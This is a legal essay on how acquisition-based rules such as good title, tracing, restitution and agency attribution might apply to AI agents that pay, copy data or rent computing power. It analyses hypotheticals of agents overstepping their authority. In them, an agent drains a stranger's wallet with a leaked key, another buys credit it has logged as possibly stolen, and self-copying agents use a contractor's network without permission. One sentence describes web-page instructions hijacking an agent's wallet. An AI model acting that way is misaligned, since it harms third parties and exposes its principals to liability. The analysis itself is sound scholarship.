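# Good title, restitution and tainted gains: legal rules about how things were acquired, applied to AI agents

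## Why the law asks how a thing was acquired

In several branches of law, whether people may keep or use something depends on how they acquired it. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle usually has to return it to its owner, even after paying a fair price. A customer whose bank credits her account by mistake must repay the money, even though she did nothing wrong. A trustee who takes a bribe must hand it over even if the trust lost nothing. A US criminal court will often refuse to admit evidence that the police found through an illegal search. These rules developed separately, in fields such as property, restitution (the law of giving back benefits) and criminal procedure. They may now apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as paying, downloading or renting servers, with little human approval of each step. An agent works for a principal, the person or company on whose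 behalf it acts. Courts have decided very few questions about such agents, so lawyers mostly have to reason by analogy from older cases.

Suppose two AI agents each have 100 digital tokens in a wallet, an account that anyone with its secret key can spend from. Customers paid the first agent its tokens for translating documents. The second agent got hold of a stranger's key and drained its tokens from the stranger's wallet. The tokens are interchangeable, so an auditor who looks only at the balances will find no difference between them. The difference is in how the agents got the tokens, because the stranger did not consent to the transfer.

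A history-sensitive rule is one whose verdict on a holding depends on how the holder acquired it as well as on what the holder has now. Suppose two wallets have the same present state *s* but different histories *h*, because one holder earned the contents and the other stole them. A rule that depends only on the present state is a function V(*s*), so it must give both wallets the same verdict, however elaborate it is. Only a rule of the form V(*s*, *h*) can distinguish them.

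How a thing is acquired matters for instructions as well as laws. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months on a retail web platform, and asks whether the agent's authority has implicit limits. Taken literally, the instruction specifies only the final balance, so a successful fraud would satisfy it.

### Historical and end-state principles

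Philosophers usually discuss this contrast in Robert Nozick's terms. In *Distributive Justice*, a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) used three principles to explain what makes a distribution of property just. A principle of acquisition governs how someone comes to own a thing that nobody owned before. A principle of transfer governs how ownership passes from one person to another, such as by sale or gift, and rules out fraud. A principle of rectification governs what should happen after somebody has broken either of the first two.

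Nozick used the first two principles to define when a person is entitled to a holding. She is entitled to it if, and only if, she acquired it justly when it was unowned or received it by a just transfer from someone who was entitled to it. An introduction to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2023) gives a simple example in which Smith steals Brown's car and gives it to Jones. Jones is not entitled to the car because Smith was not entitled to it.

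Nozick compared just transfers to the valid steps of a proof, because just transfers preserve justice as valid steps preserve truth. But he noted that a holding is not just merely because its holder could have acquired it justly, whereas a conclusion is true if it could be validly deduced from true premises, even if no one ever deduces it. A thief has exactly what he would have if his victims had given him everything he took, but he holds it unjustly because they did not give it to him.

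Nozick contrasted historical principles with what he called end-state principles, which judge a distribution by its present shape, such as whether it has the greatest total or the most equal shares. An end-state principle must treat two distributions with the same profile as equally just, so it makes no difference whether I have ten and you have five or the other way round.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates what a rule based only on incomes can miss. A, B and C have incomes of 4, 22 and 13 in one distribution and 20, 8 and 8 in another. A rule that maximises total income favours the first, by 39 to 36. But in the first, B holds A as a slave and employs C as the overseer, while in the second A is free. Slavery is a fact about the present that the figures leave out, so this example shows only that a table of incomes contains too little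 information. The thief is a better example for Nozick because the missing fact can lie entirely in the past.

Nozick's principles give a court little to apply, because he called each one a "complicated truth" and declined to formulate any of them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen tested Nozick's account with the example of a rolling pin that accidentally rolls out of one kitchen and downhill into another, where the neighbour honestly takes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, so Cohen thought Nozick had to accept that the neighbour now owns it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a process free of injustice need not confer ownership, which seems right, but it concedes that Nozick says little about what does. A mistaken bank credit raises the same problem, and courts have to resolve it. They apply the doctrine of unjust enrichment, which requires the recipient to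 give back a benefit gained at another's expense, even if the recipient did nothing wrong.

It is harder to decide how far back to look, a question Nozick raised without answering. If A took B's goat yesterday, A can return it today, but after fifty or two hundred years we can mostly only guess who would owe and who would receive. There is also an argument that present conduct should sometimes outweigh origins. Critics of Nozick imagine rulers who seize an apparatus of power built by plunder, then reform and use it only to protect people's rights. It would be odd to judge that state mainly by its founding.

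Legal systems compromise on both points. Limitation periods bar old claims, and a good-faith purchaser, meaning someone who pays for a thing without notice of another's claim, can sometimes take it free of that claim. These exceptions depart from Nozick's theory, in which one unjust step in the chain of ownership taints every later holding. But they still depend on history, because a court that protects the purchaser has to ask what she paid and what she knew at the time.

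### Claims to things and claims against persons

If a thing was wrongfully acquired at some point, the victim can have two kinds of claim: a proprietary claim to the thing itself, such as a lorry, and a personal claim against someone for a sum of money, such as $40,000. The proprietary claim can bind later holders of the lorry, with exceptions such as the one for good-faith purchasers, and the claimant benefits if the lorry rises in value. If the lorry burns and no insurance money or other substitute takes its place, the proprietary claim is lost. The personal claim remains, but it binds only the person who owes the money and is worth only what that person can pay.

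The choice between them may matter little while the holder is solvent, but it matters once the holder is insolvent. Suppose a haulage company fails with assets of $100,000, including a $40,000 lorry that its manager stole from a rival. The company also owes $360,000 to unsecured lenders and suppliers.

- If the rival has only a personal claim, her $40,000 joins the other debts. Claims of $400,000 share $100,000, everyone gets 25 cents in the dollar, and she receives $10,000.
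- If the lorry is still hers, she takes it away before the sharing begins. The other creditors divide the remaining $60,000 among claims of $360,000 and get about 17 cents in the dollar.

The other creditors lose the extra $30,000 she receives, so her priority needs a justification. The usual one is that the lorry never belonged to the company, so the creditors had no right to count on it. People often add that lenders, unlike the victim of a theft, chose to run the risk of the company's insolvency and could charge interest for it. That difference cannot justify the priority by itself, because a pedestrian knocked down by one of the company's lorries did not choose the risk either, yet she generally has to share with the lenders. The justification therefore depends on ownership, which is a less obvious ground once the manager has sold the lorry and the victim claims the proceeds instead.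 Lawyers call it tracing when she identifies a new thing, such as the proceeds, as the substitute for an old one. Following is the simpler task of tracking the same thing from hand to hand.

When an AI agent is involved, a claim for a sum of money depends on the solvency of someone other than the agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* reports, from an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, that an AI wallet cannot own property or bear liability under current US law, so the victim has to bring the claim against a user, developer or other legal person behind it. That person may be hard to find. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracking firm TRM Labs, notes that people can declare in public registries that an agent's address is theirs, but that the declaration is voluntary and most participants do not make it. A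 victim who can see the tokens but cannot identify the principal therefore has good reason to prefer a claim to the tokens themselves.

### What agents can now acquire

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how a developer usually loads an agent's wallet with stablecoins, tokens pegged to the dollar, which the agent spends on computing power, live web data and code tools without asking anyone to approve each purchase. Much of this runs through x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. The agent requests a resource, the server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary then checks the authorisation and records the transfer on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Cloudflare (2026), which sells web hosting and network services, announced in April that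 agents can also open accounts and buy its services on a user's behalf. No human has to type in card details, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026). An agent that can browse the web can also copy data, often without paying, in which case there is no payment record.

The payments are numerous, fast and tiny. Chainalysis, another blockchain-analysis firm, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, by the third quarter of 2026, as Grigera Naón reports. More than 87% were for under ten cents, and the median new wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 11.64 million payments in a 30-day window that closed in early August, worth about $639,000 in total, an average of five and a half cents each.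 Agents probably account for only a small part of the money. Hodge removed self-payments and other suspicious flows from x402's first sixteen months or so, which left $25.62 million of apparent commerce. He attributed between 0.6% and 7.5% of that to agents, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million. If a wallet always pays the same price, his test classifies it as a plain script, so the test may miss agents that do a single job.

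*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, and finds that a real purchase and a payment an operator makes to itself look identical as single transfers. To tell them apart, the researchers had to trace who funded each wallet and whether the money came back. On that evidence, 21.2% of the payments were fictitious, because the payer and payee were the same wallet or the money went round a closed loop. Another 63.8% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets, and the researchers could not attribute the remaining 15%.

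Even then, the transfers did not settle everything. Ling and colleagues point out that a treasury funding many wallets produces the same pattern whether it is a legitimate custody service or a sham. Similarly, when tokens are stolen, the ledger shows that 100 tokens went from the stranger's wallet to the agent's, and when, but someone has to establish by other means whether the stranger agreed.

### Which doctrine reaches which resource

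A claimant can seek different things depending on whether the dispute is over tokens, data or computing power. Tokens continue to exist and can be passed on to others. Copying data leaves the original in place, so returning the copy may undo very little. Computing power is gone once the agent has used it, so the only things left to return are its value or what the agent made with it.

| Resource | What a claimant can pursue | Main doctrines |
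|---|---|---|
| Money or tokens | The tokens themselves, or what someone bought with them | The nemo dat rule (nobody can transfer better ownership than they have); tracing; unjust enrichment, for mistaken payments |
| Data | Copies, and the evidence or AI models that came from them | The fruit-of-the-poisonous-tree rule, which excludes evidence derived from an illegal search or similar official wrong; model deletion, an order to destroy models built with unlawfully obtained data |
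| Computing power | Unused credit, the value of the hours used, profits | Tracing, into the unused credit; unjust enrichment, for the value; disgorgement (giving up the profits of a wrong, whether or not the victim lost as much) |

The divisions are rough. Disgorgement, for example, can also apply to profits from misused money or data.

### A running example

Several of these doctrines can apply to a single case. An agent's empty wallet receives 40 tokens stolen from a victim, and then 60 tokens from another source. The wallet is now a mixed fund, meaning it holds value from several sources that nobody can tell apart. The agent spends 75 tokens on rented computing power and later earns 30. The tracing rule a court applies determines how much of the final balance the victim can claim.

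| Event | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen tokens arrive | +40 | 40 |
| Tokens arrive from another source | +60 | 100 |
| Agent rents computing power | −75 | 25 |
| Agent earns tokens | +30 | 55 |

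## Who acquires when an AI agent acquires

Software is not a legal person, so the 55 tokens at the end of the running example must belong to someone other than the agent. A court has to attribute whatever an agent acquires to a person or a company. The candidates are the user who gave the agent its task, the deployer that runs it as a service, and the developer that built it, although one company may fill all three roles.

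The person responsible for an act may not be the person who gains from it. Liability for a wrong, such as entering a computer system without permission, usually depends on who did it, while a claim for the return of a benefit depends on who received it. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect refunds that shops owe her. The agent finds the key to a stranger's wallet in a leaked file and uses it to transfer out 100 tokens. The user's wallet receives 95, and the deployer takes 5 as its usual commission. Neither the user nor the deployer planned a theft or knows about it.

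### Tool, agent or company

The simplest view is that the agent is a tool and its acts are those of the person using it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US agency law, takes this view in a comment describing computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. On this view, the user in the example took all 100 tokens. Some wrongs against property do not require an intention to steal, so the victim might recover the full value from her, including the 5 tokens she never received. She could reply that the deployer was also using the tool, since the deployer ran the software and earned a commission.

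A court could instead apply the rules for human agents by analogy. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the main ones. A principal is liable for a wrong that the agent had actual authority to commit, or that the principal later ratified (adopted as her own). An employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of the job, but not for an independent course of conduct that serves no purpose of the employer. A principal is also liable for her own carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. The user in the example did not authorize a theft, but the agent was pursuing her refunds, so its conduct served her purpose. If she discovers what happened and keeps the 95 tokens, a court may find that she ratified it.

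The analogy with human agents is incomplete when an act falls outside the agent's authority. A human agent remains personally liable for the wrongs he commits, so the victim can sue him even if his employer is not liable. The victim of an AI agent cannot sue the agent, and may be able to pursue only the people who received the tokens.

A deployer can also put a company between itself and the agent. If the company owns the wallet, it has to return anything in the wallet that it isn't entitled to keep, so the victim has an identifiable defendant. The company's shareholders normally risk only what they invested. If the company fails and the victim has no claim to the tokens themselves, she will share its assets with the other creditors, as the haulage company's rival did because it had only a personal claim.

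Whichever approach a court prefers, a defendant may argue that the software acted by itself and that no person is to blame. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant in a civil case who developed, modified or used the AI cannot plead that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's fault, so the statute does not settle whether the user, the deployer or the developer should pay. Its effect on claims for gains is also unclear, because it concerns harm to the plaintiff, and someone who claims a wrongdoer's profits may have lost nothing.

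### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, a US appeals court treated an AI agent as a tool in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent called the Assistant. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the Assistant browsed and bought goods through users' password-protected Amazon accounts at their direction, and Amazon alleged that it did so without identifying itself as an AI agent. Amazon sued in November 2025. It had already tried technical blocks and a demand to stop, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

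Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, and on a similar California law. Under the CFAA it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, thereby obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. She reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, and that permission from the account holders did not change this. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order during the appeal, so it never took effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

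At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested an analogy in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said (Reuters, carried by Stockopedia). On 4 August the court rejected that analogy and lifted the injunction. It read "access" as entering a computer system, and held that the user had entered Amazon's with the Assistant's help. The Assistant, it wrote, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

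That phrase was not enough to clear Perplexity, because a company counts as a person under the statute and can enter a computer through a tool. The court also relied on the route the data took. The Assistant took screenshots on the user's machine and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicated with Amazon's. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook's platform. McCarthy notes that the judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

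Because of this reasoning, the ruling may not protect a deployer whose agent runs on the deployer's own servers and contacts websites directly. Cooley reports that the court expressly allowed for a different result in that situation, or where a company exercises more control over its agent. The case also shows that the party who accesses a site may not be the one who receives the information, since the users accessed Amazon but the screenshots went to Perplexity. If Amazon had sought the return of information, Perplexity would have been an obvious defendant. Amazon wanted to keep the Assistant out, so the court did not have to decide who must give anything back.

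The court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win, on an early record, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort or contract. A footnote preserved Amazon's power to restrict its users through its terms of service, so users may also face claims. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's account, compares two older disputes. In the *Cablevision* case, customers of a remote recording service counted as the makers of the copies because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, however, Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. Goldman thinks courts will now examine how much a provider does for its users, and will treat the provider as the actor above some threshold that nobody has yet defined. Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according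 to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### Whose knowledge counts

Another of the judges, John Hinderaker, asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, points out that the court did not need to answer him. The problem is harder to avoid when courts apply doctrines of good faith and notice, which depend on what someone knew. For example, a buyer who has notice of an earlier owner's claim may have to give up what they bought.

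In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal discussed knowledge at length in a dispute over 13 trades between computer programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was by far its largest market-maker, meaning its software continuously offered to buy and sell so that other traders had someone to deal with. B2C2 traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone.

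On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program, so the program could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the number of available orders fell. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

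By then the best offers came from B2C2. Boonen had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, for use when the order list was too thin for his software to calculate a price. The trades went through at roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms made a completed order irreversible.

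Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party merely ought to have known, provided it also behaved unconscionably. But nobody on either side knew that the trades were happening, let alone that anything was wrong with them.

B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so four of the five judges looked for the reasons behind its prices in the mind of its programmer, Boonen. They asked whether, when he set the fallback price, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They also took into account anything that he, or whoever ran the program, learned before the trade. A trader who discovers a fault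 and leaves his program running to profit from it would therefore get no protection.

On the evidence, Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions. He had thought such trades unlikely, and he learned of the breakdown only afterwards. The majority added that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the trades. B2C2 therefore won its contract claim. The majority also rejected the argument that B2C2 had been unjustly enriched, because the contracts were valid.

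Lord Mance dissented, objecting that the majority's test could be met only if Boonen had foreseen these particular trades or had believed that every trade at his fallback price must be a mistake. Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Boonen's email to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", was good evidence of the answer. Mance thought it unconscionable to keep a windfall that anyone would immediately recognise as the result of an error, when reversing it would hurt nobody else. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority called this kind of test artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

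The majority's rule gives traders more certainty, but it can favour a programmer who gives little thought to rare events, because a court will find that he knew less. Mance's approach works best when someone notices the error quickly. Even in this case, B2C2's software had sold slightly under a third of the bitcoin, on nine exchanges, before the reversal. B2C2 did not rely on those sales as an obstacle to undoing the trades, but in another case the buyers might have had strong claims.

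### When nobody foresaw the transaction

The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley suggests that the case might have been much harder if the software had set its own price limits. Determinism is probably the wrong criterion, though. A developer can configure a language model to give the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt, yet not know how it will answer a new one. If Boonen's program had picked prices at random from a range he had set, it would not have been deterministic, but a court could still have asked him why he chose that range. The programmer's test worked in *Quoine* because a person had chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin and could explain why in court.

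Suppose a user tells an agent to buy 1,000 hours of computing power as cheaply as possible. The agent finds a seller offering unused credit at a twentieth of the normal price. It writes in its log that the credit may come from a hijacked account but that its instruction was to minimise cost, and it buys the credit. The developer's engineers never considered the resale of computing credit, and the user has not read the log. Under the programmer's test, nobody seems to have known of this risk, even though the agent recorded it before it paid.

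It is also unclear who counts as an AI agent's programmer. Boonen was a director of B2C2 and wrote its software, so it was natural to treat his knowledge as the company's. Someone who rents a commercial agent has no such connection with the engineers who trained the model. The trial judge contrasted trading software with a kitchen blender, for which the relevant knowledge is that of the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on. A language-model agent resembles both, since its engineers shape its general behaviour and its user tells it what to do at the time.

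Parts of the majority's reasoning would still help. The judges asked about types of mistake and did not require foresight of the exact one, so a court could ask whether the user should have expected a bargain-hunting agent to sometimes come across stolen credit. They also accepted that wilful blindness amounts to actual knowledge, which might catch a deployer who switched off the logs to avoid learning their contents. But a user who had honestly never thought about the risk might well escape.

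Mance's test is easier to adapt because it does not require anyone to have known anything at the time of the trade. A court would ask what a reasonable buyer who knew the price and the seller would have concluded about the credit, and it would have to decide what else to assume that buyer knew. If the buyer is assumed to know everything the agent retrieved, the user may be held responsible for the contents of thousands of pages that no human could have read in time. If the buyer is assumed to know only what the user saw, the court would again disregard the warning in the log.

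Agency law suggests another answer, because courts often treat what a human agent knows as known to the principal. *The Phantom Agent* (2026) argues for this kind of attribution, which could let the law treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular doctrines without making the system a person. The log entry would then give the user notice that the credit might be stolen. That seems fair here, since she chose to delegate the purchase and stood to gain from the low price. But a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its decision. The rule would also penalise deployers who keep full logs, unless courts held the lack of logs against those who keep none.

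### Agents without a traceable owner

All these approaches assume that a claimant can find a principal. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers AI systems that nobody can connect to an owner, whether because of carelessness, deliberate concealment or the system's own behaviour. While a system is still traceable, he would apply accession, the rule that someone who owns one thing also owns certain things connected with it, as a cow's owner owns its calf. The person who launched the system would own what it produces and remain accountable for it. Once a system is untraceable, he would apply first possession, so that whoever captures it and puts it to productive use can own it. He also proposes bounties and subsidies for capturing these systems, partly because some owners may deliberately cut the connection to avoid tax or regulation.

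Owning an agent is different from owning what it holds. If someone captures an ownerless agent whose wallet contains the 40 stolen tokens, the tokens still have an owner, and there is no obvious reason why the captor should take priority over the victim.

Old debts are harder to deal with. If the captor becomes liable for everything the agent has done, nobody will want an agent that owes more than it is worth, unless the bounty is large. If the captor takes the agent free of past claims, an owner could abandon it and have a friend capture it, leaving the victims with nothing. A court would also need to decide how thoroughly someone must search for an owner before calling an agent untraceable, since an owner who has merely lost contact with her agent may turn up later.

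### The Algorithmic Corporation

Arbel and colleagues would try to prevent agents from becoming untraceable. They illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030, in which a user asks an AI system to improve her home internet connection. The system makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies, and the resulting network of agents uses a defence contractor's connection without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can establish which one made the decision.

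The article distinguishes two kinds of identity that agents would need. Thin identity ties every action by an AI system to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity separates AI agents from one another as lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a court could penalise the agent that did wrong. Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is insufficient, because even a careful principal often cannot predict or monitor what an agent will do. They compare relying on it alone to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart when an employee commits murder, but never the employee.

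Their solution is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, which all its official acts would have to carry. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. A claimant could trace any certified act to the A-corp and its owners, and the owners could be liable where they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

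Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the A-corp's control of resources. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, whatever they are, so the managers have a reason to share control only with agents whose goals match theirs. A-corps that choose badly will lose their assets and eventually fail. Damages also reduce the resources available for those goals, which gives the managers a reason to obey the law even if they do not value obedience in itself. An order to return stolen tokens should work similarly, and might lead a manager to check where incoming tokens came from.

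The certificate is better suited to contracts than to theft. Arbel and colleagues write that an A-corp has legally "done nothing" without the certificate, but an agent can drain a stranger's wallet with only the stranger's key. If the tokens arrive in the A-corp's own wallet, the victim can sue it as the recipient. If the agent sends them to an unregistered wallet, the certificate may not help her. An A-corp with few assets could also protect its owners from large claims, as an ordinary company can. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and suggest that governments could require A-corps as a condition of access to US markets or computing power. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor whose work they dispute, wants to ban algorithms from running businesses because he expects such businesses to be useful mostly for crime.

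Shruti Rajagopalan makes a different objection to legal personhood for AI, in a paper summarised by Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding agents to account. Roman associations, Hindu idols and modern companies have all been legal persons, but they acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have human owners but AI managers. A court could question the owners about a suspicious purchase, but they might know no more about it than the user who never read her agent's log.

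## Good title: when a buyer gets ownership from a seller who had none

When an agent buys stolen tokens and a court treats its principal as the buyer, the court still has to decide whether the principal owns the tokens. Property law starts from the nemo dat rule, under which nobody can transfer better ownership than they have. The exceptions to this rule vary with the country, the kind of property and what the buyer knew.

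Suppose a thief steals Anna's camera and sells it to Ben for $900. Ben sells it to Carol for $1,000, and Carol sells it to David for $1,100. All three buyers are honest. The thief never owned the camera, so Ben got possession but not ownership, and neither he nor Carol had ownership to pass on. When Anna finds David with the camera, she can demand it back without paying him. Anderson, Shumailov and colleagues (2018) give the same example with a horse in *Bitcoin Redux*. They call the result natural justice, but add that it casts some doubt over everybody's ownership, since any buyer might one day face a claim from an earlier owner.

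David's remedy is against Carol, because sellers ordinarily promise, at least implicitly, that they have the right to sell, and Carol broke that promise. She can claim from Ben for the same reason, and Ben can claim from the thief. If the thief has vanished, the loss falls on Ben, who bought from him. If Carol is insolvent, it falls on David.

Anna can also sue one of the buyers for the camera's value instead of seeking its return. The tort of conversion covers dealing with goods in a way that is inconsistent with the owner's rights, and honesty is no defence.

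### Four exceptions

*Voidable title.* If a swindler instead buys the camera from Anna with a cheque that bounces, he gets a voidable title, which is valid until she cancels the sale, because she intended to transfer ownership. A thief's title is void, meaning that he has none. Section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that US states enact with their own variations, allows a person with voidable title to pass good title to a good-faith purchaser for value, so Ben keeps the camera if he bought it honestly.

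In both cases Ben sees a man with a camera to sell, and the only difference is the part Anna played. The usual reason for making her bear the loss in the swindler's case is that she chose to deal with him and could have waited for the cheque to clear. Similar reasoning supports the section's rule for an owner who leaves goods with a merchant who deals in goods of that kind. If Anna takes her camera for repair to a shop that also sells cameras, and the shop sells it, an ordinary customer gets her title.

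With AI agents, theft and fraud may be hard to distinguish. An attacker who copies a wallet's key resembles a thief, and one who persuades an agent to pay a false invoice resembles a swindler. Someone who hides instructions in a web page that cause a visiting agent to empty its wallet is harder to classify, because the wallet's owner gave the agent power to pay but never meant to make that transfer.

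Someone who receives stolen money can keep it if they took it in good faith and for value, as Anderson and colleagues explain. Blockworks' *When crypto is more like a car than money* gives the example of a thief who spends a stolen $100 bill at a grocery store. It says the store keeps the bill "no matter what", which is too broad, because a grocer who saw the theft gets no protection. The English courts settled the main point in *Miller v Race* (1758), which held that an innkeeper owned a banknote he had honestly taken after a robber stole it from the mail. People could hardly use banknotes for payment if they had to investigate where each one came from.

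England once had an exception called market overt. If the thief sold Anna's camera openly in a public market between dawn and dusk, the buyer owned it. This encouraged people to trade where the king could tax them, and victims knew where to look for their property. Anderson and colleagues report that Britain abolished the exception in 1995, after thieves had used it to sell stolen antiques.

Under Article 2276 of the French Civil Code, possession of a movable thing is equivalent to title. Article 2276 also gives the victim of a theft three years to reclaim the thing, an exception to the rule Blockworks describes as "finders keepers". If the buyer got it at a market or from a merchant who sells similar things, the owner must refund the price. Anna could therefore recover her camera from David within three years, and would have to pay him $1,100 only if Carol was a dealer or had sold it in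 a market. Louisiana, whose law has French roots, also makes owners refund people who bought from such merchants or at public auctions.

These rules decide whether the original owner or the buyer bears the loss when both are innocent. Protecting buyers makes trade cheaper because they can spend less on checking a seller's ownership. It also gives owners a reason to guard their property. Protecting owners makes stolen goods harder to sell, which lowers their price and so the reward for stealing. A public ledger makes a token's history cheaper to check, so it seems fairer to expect buyers of tokens to check it. But the check may still cost more than the payment if the payment is only a few cents.

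### Value, good faith and notice

Most of the exceptions require the buyer to have given value, acted in good faith and had no notice of another person's claim. Someone who receives a gift has not given value, and someone who has only promised to pay may not have either. Under the part of the UCC that deals with tokens, a promise to pay generally counts as value only to the extent that the buyer has performed it, so a buyer who learns of the theft before paying can usually still back out without loss.

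Good faith requires honesty. For merchants in New York, it also requires "observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing in the trade", according to Justia's *Definitions and Index of Definitions* (2024). An honest but careless dealer can therefore fail the test. A court may treat a business whose agent buys tokens all day more like a dealer than a private customer, although courts have not yet settled what standards are reasonable in that trade.

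A buyer can have notice of a fact without knowing it. Under the UCC's general definition, people have notice of a fact if they know it, have received a notification of it, or have reason to know it from what else they know. A buyer who sees a filed-off serial number has notice that something may be wrong, even if he avoids thinking about it. Anderson and colleagues apply the idea to mixers, services that pool many people's coins to hide where each came from. They argue that every later buyer is on notice because the ledger shows that the coin passed through a mixer. On this view, a customer who puts in one tainted coin and nine clean ones, hoping for ten clean coins, may get back ten tainted ones. That probably goes too far as a general rule, because some people use mixers for privacy, but a buyer who ignores a mixer in a token's recent history would be taking a risk.

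New York has a more lenient test for buyers of certain tokens. They have notice of a claim only if they know of it, or know enough that taking the token amounts to bad faith. The statute, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), applies this test only to electronic records that would be a "draft" or a "note" (a written order or promise to pay) if they were on signed paper. Bitcoin contains no such order or promise, so the ordinary test of notice should apply to it. The law firm Carter Ledyard describes the New York test more broadly, as the one for acquiring these electronic records generally.

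### Why a later buyer may know of the theft

In the version where the swindler bought Anna's camera, Ben gets good title if he then bought it honestly. If Anna publicises the fraud, and Carol reads about it but buys the camera from Ben anyway, Carol also gets good title, because Ben had it and could pass it on. Lawyers call this the shelter principle. Without it, Ben could sell the camera only to people who had not heard about the fraud, and Anna could destroy most of its value to him by publicising what happened. Equity, the branch of English law that governs trusts, limits the principle. A trustee who sold property in breach of trust cannot take it free of the trust by buying it back from an innocent purchaser.

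The UK Supreme Court's *Byers and others v Saudi National Bank* (2023) shows how far the reasoning can go. Between 2002 and 2008, Mr Al-Sanea acquired shares in five Saudi companies and held them on trust for an investment company, SICL. He was the legal owner, and SICL had what English law calls an equitable interest, the right to benefit from the shares. In September 2009 he transferred the shares to Samba, a Saudi bank, in breach of the trust. Cooley's *UK Supreme Court Confirms Requirements for Claims in ‘Knowing Receipt’* says he did so to settle a debt.

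SICL went into liquidation that month. In 2017 the company and its liquidators sued Samba for knowing receipt, a personal claim against someone who receives trust property knowing that the transfer breaches the trust. Saudi law governed the transfer, and it does not recognise the English distinction between legal and equitable ownership. Samba therefore became sole owner when it received the shares, and SICL's interest ended.

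The court unanimously dismissed the claim. It reasoned by analogy with a good-faith purchaser, who takes trust property free of the beneficiary's interest. That interest does not revive if the purchaser later discovers the breach of trust or sells to somebody who knows about it, so the beneficiary has no claim for knowing receipt in either situation. The court saw no reason for a different result where foreign law, rather than an innocent purchase, had ended the interest. Samba's alleged knowledge could not help SICL, because SICL no longer had an interest in the shares once the bank held them.

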